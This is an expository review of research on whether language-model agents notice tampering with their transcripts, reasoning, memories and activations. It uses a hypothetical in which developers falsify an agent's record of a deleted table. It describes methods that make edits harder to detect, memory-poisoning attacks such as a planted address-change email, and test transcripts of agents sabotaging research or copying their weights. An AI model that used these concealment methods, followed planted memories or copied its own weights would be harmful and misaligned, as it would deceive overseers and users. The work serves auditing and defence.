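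The researchers also rewrote insertions in absurd styles. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of those in pirate dialect, while DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none. DeepSeek V3 presumably didn't treat style as evidence of who wrote a message, or couldn't do so for its own messages.

Developers can also make an insertion sound more like the model. When the researchers gave each model five of its own unaltered answers to imitate while writing the insertions, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, and to zero for the other two kinds of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. The developers in the deleted-table case would have the agent's entire transcript to imitate, so they could probably remove most of the stylistic evidence easily.

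Claude Opus 4.5 resisted altered reasoning more often on serious subjects but was worse at detecting it. On 331 questions about ethics and attitudes such as power-seeking, it resisted 87% of altered reasoning, compared with 49% for everyday preferences. Its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing. Among 493 continuations that resisted the inserted text, the researchers found essentially none that said somebody else had written it. The model either objected to the question or treated the text as its own mistake, for example by saying it had overthought its previous answer.

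An agent that doubts the disk story might likewise withdraw its earlier explanation and apologise for getting it wrong. An investigator would then have no sign that the developers had written that explanation.

### How the question changes the answer

The detection rates above come from a question that described tampering and required an immediate answer. Wang and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether "every word in your previous turns" was its own, without mentioning prefills, and detection fell for every kind of alteration. Letting the model reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning to 96%. On altered earlier replies, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% when the model could reason first or was given a list of signs to look for.

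The very high detection scores on altered reasoning, including 95% under the strongest prompting, warrant some caution. Outsiders can't edit the hidden reasoning of closed models like Claude Opus 4.5, so the researchers put the reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that opens a block of thinking. When the model explained why it had flagged such text, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, mainly this tag, which it rarely produces for casual questions. A developer who edited the real hidden reasoning wouldn't leave that clue. However, the paper's examples of unaltered replies contain the same tag, so the tag can't fully explain how the model distinguished altered from unaltered text, and the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

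A warning before the conversation also raised Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points. But with the warning, the model abandoned its genuine earlier replies more often, in 12% of cases rather than 1%. An agent with a standing warning about edited transcripts might therefore start to doubt accurate records.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, compared two questions about the same altered replies. They gave ten open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, harmful requests that the models would normally refuse, and forced each reply to begin with agreement. They then asked either "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" or "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Saying that the reply was intended, or that nobody had tampered with it, counted as claiming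 it. They measured recognition as

gap = share of normal replies claimed − share of prefilled replies claimed

On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the prefilled replies. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap between normal and prefilled replies, claiming about 87% of the normal ones and 13% of the prefilled ones, a difference of 74 points. A model that claims every reply or none has a gap of zero. But when the researchers asked about tampering, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B almost always denied it, whether or not the reply had been altered. These models often disowned a reply while denying that anyone had interfered with it.

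In the deleted-table case, such a model would confidently answer "no" to an investigator who asked only about tampering. Asking whether it meant what it said might get a more useful answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that recognition depended heavily on the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. When they removed the main internal direction linked to refusal from the weights of six models, the gap fell to nearly zero in all of them. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in several models, so refusal isn't the only mechanism. When the inserted text was harmless and on an unrelated subject, the gap disappeared in the Qwen models but remained in the Gemma models. A model like Qwen would therefore probably not disown a harmless sentence about a failed disk.

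The researchers fine-tuned nine of the models to claim their normal replies and reject the prefilled ones. The gap widened in every model from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the trained models also became more likely to continue a harmful reply that somebody else had started, perhaps because both behaviours use the same weights.

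### Attributing whole jobs

An agent's transcript gives a model much more evidence to check than a single preference does, including tool calls, error messages and repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 transcripts, all invented by a language model, in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the earlier messages were its own, it denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts.

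The test had no control group, because the researchers had no transcripts of the tested models really behaving this way, so the result can't establish strong detection. The model's balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 94%, depending on how often it would also disown its own misconduct, which nobody knows. An investigator would need to know that rate, because an agent that always denies having deleted a table would look very good at detecting false records of deletions.

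The researchers then used harmless transcripts, for which they did have controls. Six models produced transcripts of software repairs from the SWE-bench test, office tasks and ordinary chats, and then judged which were their own. When the researchers tested a Claude model, they left out transcripts by other Claude models. The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage for two wordings of the question. In the plain version, the researchers asked whether somebody had inserted the messages. In the detailed version, they also explained how prefills work and what signs to look for.

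| Model | Repairs, plain | Repairs, detailed | Chats, plain | Chats, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 86.3 | 49.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

No model did well on every task. Claude Opus 4.5 could identify its own repairs but not its own chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. If the models had a general ability to recognise their own work, the results should have been more consistent.

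Part of the explanation is that models used clues that had little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini once claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias, answering "not me" to nearly all repairs, including most of its own successful ones.

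A bias towards success would be especially misleading in the deleted-table case. The genuine transcript shows the agent making a serious mistake, while the false one shows it working competently until a disk failed. An agent with this bias might accept the false transcript as its own and reject the genuine one.

Formatting was another false clue. The evaluation software, Inspect, had added tags containing a message identifier to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The models could see these tags, but people reading the transcripts in Inspect's viewer couldn't. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing them shifted Opus 4.5's answers about the chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

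Tags like these can be evidence of how a transcript reached the model, but not of who composed a message. If the developers' editing tool left similar marks around the false disk error, the agent might notice them, as might an investigator who read the raw text that the company sends to the model. The marks would be weak evidence of editing if the company's software also added them whenever it reloaded an untouched transcript.

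### What models say when nobody asks

In the deleted-table case, nobody tells the agent that its transcript might be false. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the alterations models can detect when asked to those they mention unprompted. They took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant reply in each, using several sources and methods. This gave 2,772 test items, including unaltered ones, for each of 14 models.

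When asked, the models rated how likely a particular reply was to have come from a different source than the other assistant replies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 80%. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 34%, so it usually rated the replacements as less suspicious than the originals. The models hadn't written the original replies for this test, so they had to spot the odd one out rather than recognise their own writing. Scores varied little with which model had written the replacement.

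The researchers also put the same conversations into the models' message histories and asked them to continue helping. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering, whether or not the conversation had been altered. The researchers replaced an assistant reply in one conversation, about coping with a Holocaust denier, with a passage about LangChain, a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked about it, but when told to continue, it went back to the original subject and didn't mention the replaced reply.

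Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 raised the subject of tampering unprompted. In one example, the inserted replies showed the assistant boasting about committing fraud, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered that these were "not things I would actually say". The researchers picked this example for its clarity, and its content is more shocking than a false report of a disk failure.

Models point out misconduct somewhat more often than tampering. When given the transcripts of sabotage and similar acts, Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged without prompting that the earlier actions were wrong in about 48% of cases. Most models did so in fewer than 10% of cases, although many of them stopped misbehaving. An agent could therefore read an altered record and act sensibly from then on without telling anyone that something looked wrong.

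### Removing steps from a chain of thought

Most of these tests add or replace text, but developers who want to erase evidence may only need to delete text. Napa and colleagues tested deletions and other changes to the written reasoning of four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The reasoning was about science questions, a broad academic exam and competition mathematics.

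The researchers changed the reasoning in six ways: inserting one irrelevant step, deleting one step, deleting the last half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing a longer stretch, or replacing the reasoning with another model's. In the detection tests, they altered half of the reasoning chains, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They told the models that somebody might have altered the reasoning.

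Most results were close to chance. Even when the researchers deleted the entire second half of the reasoning, accuracy on the science questions and the academic exam usually wasn't clearly better than guessing. Models did better on the mathematics problems, but there were only 30 of them. In early tests without a warning, the models did no better than chance and didn't comment on missing or replaced reasoning.

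In a separate task, the researchers told the models that someone had changed one step and what kind of change it was, then asked them to find it. On the academic exam, the models found between 42.5% and 89.5% of the irrelevant insertions, depending on the model, but only a low single-digit percentage of deleted or paraphrased steps. If a chain has 50 steps, picking one at random would succeed 2% of the time, so the models probably did little better than chance on those changes.

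The irrelevant step was easy to find because it was always a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. In a related test of whether models noticed a change while still reasoning, the researchers replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was on topic but didn't follow from the previous step, and detection accuracy fell to well below 50%. A model that can spot a sentence about the rainforest in a calculation might still miss a plausible false statement about a disk.

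Deletion is harder to detect because every remaining word is genuine. The model has no foreign style or false claim to notice, so it has to infer the deletion from the gap it leaves. Kimi K2.5 once did this when it noticed that its reasoning, which took the options of a multiple-choice question in order, went from G to I without discussing H.

The deleted-table transcript could contain a similar gap. Suppose the agent wrote a plan to check the date filter, run the deletion and count the remaining rows, and the developers removed only the deletion from the transcript. The plan would still list the missing step. To hide the gap, the developers would also have to edit the plan and any later message that mentioned the deletion. If they found every reference, the shorter transcript might look normal.

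The models didn't seem to have any special knowledge of their own reasoning either. Napa and colleagues repeated two of the tests with reasoning chains written by other models, and told the models this. On the academic exam, accuracy was about the same as for the models' own chains, with no statistically significant difference for any model. When models did find a change, they seem to have used evidence that any careful reader could use. For example, Qwen3 noticed that a replacement chain had attached the wrong letters to the answer options.

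Cywiński and colleagues reached similar conclusions in an earlier, informal study published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2025. According to Napa and colleagues' summary, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

Models can also adopt a false result when the evidence against it is still in their context. Older reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, had trouble rejecting a falsified result at the end of a calculation, even when prompted to check it. A model could repeat the correct steps of a multiplication and then give the wrong product. Similarly, in the deleted-table case, an agent could describe running the delete command and still conclude that a disk had failed.

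A model can correct such an error without noticing that someone introduced it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) changes one step in a correct chain of thought, for instance by adding an invented fact or random characters, and lets the model continue. It then measures whether the model recovers, which the model can do just by redoing the calculation.

### Why the results differ, and what newer models might do

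The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Wang and colleagues got their best results from Claude models, while the open models in their preference tests hardly detected anything. Napa and colleagues could test only open models, because the strongest closed ones don't let outsiders insert reasoning. Their results are fairly consistent with Wang's preference tests on open models. Warnings also affect detection, but they don't explain the difference between the studies, since the open models still did poorly when warned.

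The kind of change probably matters just as much. A model shown a false preference can answer the question again and compare the result with the transcript. Its weights haven't changed, so it will often make its usual choice. A model shown a shortened solution to a mathematics problem can solve it again, but it can't learn from this whether its earlier solution was longer. The agent in the deleted-table case can at most consider whether it would have written a particular command, and the false transcript may contain only commands it would have written.

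No published test of prefill awareness appears to cover the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Their ability to recognise style suggests that they could do better than the models already tested. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which AI had written a single story, news article or opinion piece. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, they were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

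This could make it harder for developers to hide text written by a person or by another company's model. It would help the agent much less if developers had its own model write the replacement, because naming the right company wouldn't expose the change. The texts were also complete pieces of writing, which offer more evidence than an altered line in a transcript. Desai and colleagues asked directly who the author was, whereas the older models almost never raised the question themselves.

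An agent that recognized its own writing perfectly could still miss some changes to the transcript. The developers could alter only the database's reply, so that a successful deletion became a disk error. Because the agent didn't write that reply, recognizing its own style wouldn't help it detect the change. It would need to find a conflict with something else, such as its own later messages or the current state of the server.

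## Edits to an agent's stored memories

In a new session, an agent's only information about earlier jobs is usually its stored memory, most of which its own model wrote. By the time the developers decide to change the record of the deleted table, the agent may have written several notes about the deletion and based other notes on them.

### How one mistake becomes many records

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how memory software such as the open-source package mem0 builds up its records. When new messages arrive, the software searches for related memories and shows them to a language model together with the messages. The model then writes new memories, such as single facts or a summary. For each one, the software computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to an index so that later searches can find the memory and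 show it to the model when it writes more. In one test, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns.

The deletion might pass through such a system like this:

| Stage | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Raw log | The delete command, the database's reply and the customer's messages |
| Extracted note | "I misread a date filter and deleted the customer's table" |
| Summary | "One customer lost a table this week through our mistake" |
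| Search index | Embeddings of the note and the summary |
| Context of a later session | Whichever records the search returns |
| Plan or new note | "Count the matching rows before every deletion" |

Suppose the developers replace only the extracted note with one about a failed disk. The log still contains the command, and the summary still mentions a mistake. The agent still counts rows before every deletion, which a disk failure would not explain. If the index keeps the old note's embedding, someone could reconstruct much of the text from it. The database may hold deleted text in unused parts of its files, and backups made before the edit still contain the old note. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0's delete operation copies the deleted text into a history table.

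To measure how much survives deletion, researchers planted secrets, such as a door code, in long conversations and then deleted the messages containing them. They gave a simulated attacker every stored file and the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When the researchers encrypted each memory separately and destroyed the key to the deleted message, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories.

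*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for summaries. Deleting only the raw record made no measurable difference to what the summaries revealed. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, and replacing it with a redaction marker each removed the information, but only the marker would show a later reader that something used to be there.

Some traces of an edit may lie outside the text. According to the survey by Lin and colleagues, some systems save a model's internal computations on a text and reuse them. In one such system, reusing the saved computations sometimes led to different decisions than rereading the same visible text, because the computations carried information from the context in which the system had made them. Developers who edited a note but not the saved computations might therefore leave some influence of the old version behind.

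### Correcting the descendants too

To make the disk story consistent, the developers need to know which later memories depend on the original note. This resembles tracking ripple effects in edited weights, except that software can record the dependencies as they arise. Ameur and colleagues use a cautious rule that treats everything the model saw while writing a memory as a source of that memory. The rule catches every dependency inside the system, but it also flags memories that the note never influenced.

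If a memory has f source messages and someone removes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives only if none of its sources are among them:

chance of survival ≈ (1 − p)^f

The researchers' system, Linera, makes each memory's encryption key depend on the keys of its sources, so destroying one key makes every memory derived from it unreadable. With Linera, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. But memories with more sources are more likely to be lost. When 1% of messages are deleted, a memory with four sources has a 96% chance of surviving, while one with 100 sources has a 37% chance. In the tests, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the memories written from four-message windows and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. A company that used Linera to hide a deletion could therefore lose many unrelated memories, and an auditor might well notice the gap.

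Ordinary memory systems don't follow dependencies this thoroughly. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them after someone deleted or corrected an original record, or after a tool change made it obsolete. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records stayed in use, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions relied on invalid information.

Their own method withdraws every affected record, rebuilds what it can from the corrected source, and checks each result before putting it back. After corrections, it restored 45.1% of the candidates for rebuilding in one benchmark and 33.1% in another. No outdated record stayed in use, but this follows from the design, which assumes the system has a complete list of dependencies.

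Such a tool would work just as well with a false source. If the developers replaced the delete command in the log with a disk error and ran the repair, the new summaries and lessons could all agree with the false entry. Good dependency tracking therefore makes a thorough hidden correction easier. But if the developers left the list of dependencies intact, an auditor could also use it to find which records to examine.

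Even a complete clean-up may not undo everything the agent has learned. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent developed new skills from earlier ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### Clues in records that never mention the deletion

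Some of the evidence about the table is independent of the agent's note. The customer wrote emails, an engineer repaired the filter code, and a support agent may have recorded an apology in its own memory. Even if none of these records mentions that the agent deleted the table, together they may leave little doubt that it did.

*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in 15 long simulated conversations. Each secret had at least one message that stated it and about eight that only hinted at it. No single hint was enough to reveal the secret, but about 16 minimal combinations were. Fully removing a secret meant breaking all the combinations, which took three well-chosen deletions on average.

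The researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, then questioned a model. Its success rate fell by 12 to 50 percentage points when it relied on the memory system's own search, but it still answered correctly 85% to 99% of the time when they gave it the surviving hints directly. They then had a language model choose ten more messages to delete from among 20 search results. Ten deletions could have removed every hint, but a model given the hints that were left still worked out 39% to 76% of the secrets.

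In one system, the success rate after this larger clean-up was 10.3% when the model used the system's own search and 44.3% when it was given the hints. An agent could therefore appear to know nothing about the deletion while an auditor reconstructed the deleted information from the same store. The auditor would have a harder job than the model in this test, though, because nobody would have marked the relevant messages. Conversations averaged 2,893 turns, and each secret came with about 27 messages that looked relevant but weren't.

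Gaps and disagreements between records also arise without any editing. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tested what memory software saved by choosing a set of facts and then generating simulated emails and chats that contained them. One way of writing notes captured 74.6% of the facts, and a more careful one captured 84.5%. A missing note about the deletion would therefore be weak evidence that someone had removed it. Lin and colleagues also cite tests in which stored notes sometimes contained more confident versions of users' claims.

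### Whether agents go back to the source

An agent that finds the disk note could open the original log before relying on it. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes an agent that doesn't check its stored note. The agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, sends money and saves the account in its memory. Later, the number is reassigned to a different person in the contacts database, and nobody tells the agent. When the user asks for another payment, the agent finds its old note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger.

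Checking every memory would be wasteful. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that whether to check should depend on the planned action and how much harm a mistake could do. On that view, an agent might reasonably trust the note when writing a routine report about disks, but should open the log before running another deletion.

*When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared rereading with several ways of maintaining memory. Two small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, had to list a patient's medications from intensive-care records. After the first list, Chu replaced one pharmacy order with one that doubled a drug's strength, then asked for a new list. The table shows how many of 13 patients' lists included the new strength.

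| What the model had in front of it | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Current documents, no memory | 13 | 13 |
| Memory rebuilt from the start | 8 | 9 |
| Memory with only the affected notes rebuilt | 9 | 8 |
| Memory with the old notes left in place | 0 | 0 |

With the old notes in place, both models listed the old strength for 8 of the 13 patients. They couldn't have detected a conflict, because they were given only the notes. With rebuilt memories, their input always included the new strength. In all 18 misses, the model left the drug out, and in 16 of them it had already done so before the change.

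The advantage of rereading is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Chu also required the models to keep every other medication on the list, rereading succeeded for 9 patients with Qwen and 10 with Mistral. Rebuilding only the affected notes succeeded for 8 and 7, and the difference was not significant. In a follow-up with 19 other patients, rereading again picked up every replacement, but none of the four main comparisons was statistically significant.

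Rereading records sometimes uses fewer tokens than relying on stored memories. For short records, the memory system that rebuilt only the affected notes used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading. For records of about 10,000 tokens, after 2 to 14 uses memory had used fewer total tokens than rereading everything, but reading only the relevant documents always used the fewest. A company could therefore have its agent reopen one short log before a risky job, though this wouldn't help if the developers had changed the log too.

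Chu's software decided what the models read, so the experiment can't show what an agent does when it finds two conflicting accounts. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg, without saying that they have stopped cycling. The researchers asked three kinds of question. They asked directly whether the user still cycles to work. They asked for a bicycle maintenance plan on the false premise that the user rides every day. They also made an ordinary request for a commuting plan, without mentioning the bicycle or the leg.

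The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems running on GPT-4o mini. The other rows show models that received the conversation itself.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
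| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Newer models may do better, but an investigator would probably learn more by asking "Did a disk failure destroy the table?" than "Since a disk failure destroyed the table, what should we tell the customer?" Indirect conflicts were also harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% on direct questions when the old and new statements concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, but 69% when it had to work out that a change in one thing affected another.

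LightMem's search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, but even then, 99% of its answers to the false-premise questions were wrong. When new evidence first arrived, LightMem found the matching old memory 60.5% of the time and classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. CUPMem, the researchers' own system, does better largely because it decides whether each old memory still holds as soon as new evidence arrives.

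An agent that resolves conflicts between memories correctly may still not suspect tampering. In STALE, old memories become wrong because the user's life has changed. If the false disk note is dated later than the original, an agent that handles such updates well might mistake it for one.

### Looking for planted memories

Most security work on agent memory concerns outsiders who try to plant harmful records. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked office assistants by email. In one example, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker. Across five agents and four language models, about 98% of the planted messages got into memory, and the attacks had an average activation rate of about 60%.

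Their defence, AM-Sentry, combines rules about what the agent may save with an optional screen that reviews each memory before the agent uses it. The rules come in three levels of strictness, and the screen removes memories that contain hidden instructions. The researchers report that with AM-Sentry the attacks succeeded much less often and the agents remained useful.

A false note about a disk would probably pass because it is plausible, contains no instructions and sends nothing to a stranger. The developers would alter the memory store from outside the agent, which the researchers assume nobody can do.

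Lin and colleagues recommend some controls that don't depend on a record looking suspicious, including checking who may write a memory, keeping its source visible, and being able to restore an earlier state.

### Recording where a memory came from

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that detection is the wrong approach to protecting memory. A planted memory can look harmless until the agent uses it, so a scan may have nothing to find. Attackers can also change the signals a detector relies on. For example, the agent may rewrite a malicious web page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or several planted copies may look like independent agreement.

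Louck instead proposes limiting what the agent may do with a memory based on the channel it came through. Trusted software records the channel when the memory is written, and a note based on an untrusted web page stays untrusted even if the agent rewords it. The agent can take a consequential action based on that note only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that particular action.

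Louck used software to check this design by exploring every state of a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A rule based on content allowed an unsafe action after a paraphrase, but the rule based on origin allowed none in any of the 3,270 reachable states. In tests with eight language models, attacks that disguised a memory's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against this one.

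The argument is convincing for its intended purpose, which is to stop outsiders' text from triggering actions. It is weaker for the deleted table, because the guarantees assume that the software labels every channel correctly, and the developers control that software. If they enter the disk note through their own account, the note counts as trusted and the agent can act on it without confirmation. They could also label the note as the agent's own work.

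An honest label would still help an auditor by showing that a developer wrote the note two days after the deletion, although it is presented as the agent's record of that night. The label wouldn't show whether the disk had really failed, so the auditor would also have to compare the note's content with the database log and the support ticket.

Keeping the source in the text can also help the agent. An agent that reads "the developers report that a disk failed" can more easily consider other accounts than one that reads "a disk failed". Spencer planted unsupported claims in simulated messages and tested which memory systems later repeated them as facts. A system that stored each claim along with who made it repeated none of them as fact in 42 trials, while some systems that stored only the claims did repeat them.

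### Chaining records together

Louck's design also keeps a log that makes later changes visible. It uses a hash chain, in which each record's digest, or hash, depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the function that computes hashes. In a toy version, a number represents each record, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the current record's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from h₀ = 0. The developers then replace the agent's mistake in record 2 with a disk failure, which changes the number representing that record from 45 to 58.

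| Record | Original number | Original hash | New number | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer asks for old rows to be deleted | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Cause of the loss | 45 | 29 | 58 | 42 |
| 3. Agent tells the customer the table is gone | 30 | 33 | 30 | 24 |

The developers haven't edited record 3, but its hash changes because it is computed partly from the hash of record 2. If they don't update the stored hashes, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 42 for record 2 and finds 29 in the store. If they correct only that hash, the mismatch moves to record 3. With the toy function, it is easy to find edits that don't change the hash, since 145 would give record 2 the same hash as 45, but real hash functions don't have this weakness.

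As with single digests, the chain gives no protection if the developers control every copy of it, because they can recompute the hashes as 12, 42 and 24. But an auditor who had already received the number 33 would see that record 3 now produces 24. Because this number depends on all three records, the mismatch shows that at least one of them has changed, but the auditor would need the earlier hashes or an old backup to find out which.

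The developers could still replace a record before the auditor receives a hash that covers it, so the company would need to send a hash after every record instead of once a day.

### Overwriting a record or adding a correction

The developers could also correct the record openly by leaving the original note in place and adding a dated entry recording who changed the explanation and why. If the new explanation were false, an investigator could still compare it with the old one. *MoM* (2026) points out that when a memory system overwrites a record, nobody can recover from a wrong change using the memory alone. Openness can also help the agent. In the grid-filling experiment described earlier, a truthful note about an error improved the agents' later entries, while rewriting the faulty action made them worse.

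Keeping the old entry creates a different risk, because the agent may act on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored withdrawn policies and their replacements in five memory systems. One old policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two of the systems returned both versions and always ranked the withdrawn one first, though one of them did so only with its normal filter switched off. In 43.1% of trials with nine language models, the model then took the action that the current policy prohibited.

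The models saw the text of both policies, but not the dates or the mark showing that one had been withdrawn. Telling them to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, while filtering out the marked records lowered it to zero. Checking where the policies came from wouldn't have helped, because the organisation had written both.

Even when an agent can see the history, the history's format matters. In Spencer's tests, a system that stored old and new versions as separate dated entries got 72 of 81 questions about changed facts right, while one that kept the history in ordinary sentences got 79 right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* that an outdated record can be wrong for a question about the present but essential for one about how things changed, so old versions shouldn't be removed from every search. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory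 for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every version but leaves the old ones out of normal searches unless someone asks for them. With such a system, the agent planning its next deletion would see the current explanation, and the investigator could see both the old and current ones.

Keeping every version can conflict with a duty to delete. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, and the old note about the table might name an employee of the customer. Lin and colleagues warn that restoring an earlier state of the memory can also bring back something a person has asked the company to erase. In a hash chain, no one could recompute the hash of record 2 if its text were removed.

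The company may be able to get around this by destroying encryption keys, as Ameur and colleagues do. It could encrypt each record and compute the chain from the encrypted text. Destroying a record's key would then make the record unreadable without changing any hash. Computing the chain from the readable text would be less safe, because someone could guess a short record and check whether the guess produced the same hash.

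Developers could misuse this method by destroying the key to the agent's confession and citing the customer's request. The auditor would see the record but couldn't read it. Encrypting personal details separately would make that excuse harder to use, because the company could erase the employee's name and still keep the sentence about the date filter.

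## Whether a model can sense changes to its own internal workings

Suppose the developers have edited the agent's weights and made every transcript, note and log agree with the disk story. The agent then has no text that contradicts the story, but it might still notice the edit if it could detect something unusual in its own processing. Researchers have mostly tested this ability by changing a model's activations, because they can do so without changing the text the model reads.

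### Adding a concept to a model's activations

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. It starts by finding a vector that represents a concept. Lindsey recorded a model's activations at one layer for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for the same prompt with 100 other words:

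v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The method then adds a multiple of v to the same layer's activations while the model processes a different text:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the normal activations and α is the strength of the injection. If the activations for bread are (5, 2) and the average for other words is (2, 1), then v is the difference, (3, 1). With α = 2, normal activations of (1, 4) become (1, 4) + 2 × (3, 1) = (7, 6). The later layers then receive activations that partly represent bread, although the text doesn't mention bread.

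Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. The injection began just before Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before or while naming the concept.

The order matters because a strong injection makes a model talk about bread whether or not it detects the injection. After a few sentences about bread, the model could infer from its own answer, as any reader could, that something had pushed it towards the subject. If it reports the injection in its first few words, it doesn't yet have that evidence. The yes-or-no question also helps, because a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

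| Models | Successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% at the best layer and strength | None in 100 trials |
| Seven other released Claude models | Lower | None in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to avoid refusing requests | Varied | High in some versions |
| Models with no chat training | No more than their false alarms | Fairly high |

Zero false alarms in 100 trials is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 3%. The success rate also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses to injections suggested that it had recognised one. An agent with a hidden correction would not be asked even this general question.

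Opus 4 and 4.1 are both more than a year old, and Lindsey expected the ability to improve in more capable models.

Another of Lindsey's experiments helps explain how models recognise prefills. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and put an unrelated word such as "bread" in its reply. When asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread while the model was processing the sentence, it often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with what it was about to say.

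This check could also work on an old transcript, because the activations before an altered word depend only on the text before it. However, it tests only whether the word was likely. A sentence about a disk failure would probably pass if the agent might well have written it.

### What models detect but don't report

Models may detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the start of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so traces remained only in its saved computations on the earlier text.

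They measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". Without any background information, it was 0.2% when nothing was injected and 0.3% after an injection. They also tested the model with a document explaining how a model's earlier processing can affect its later processing, together with the abstract of Lindsey's study. With this information, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only to 0.8%. This gives a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

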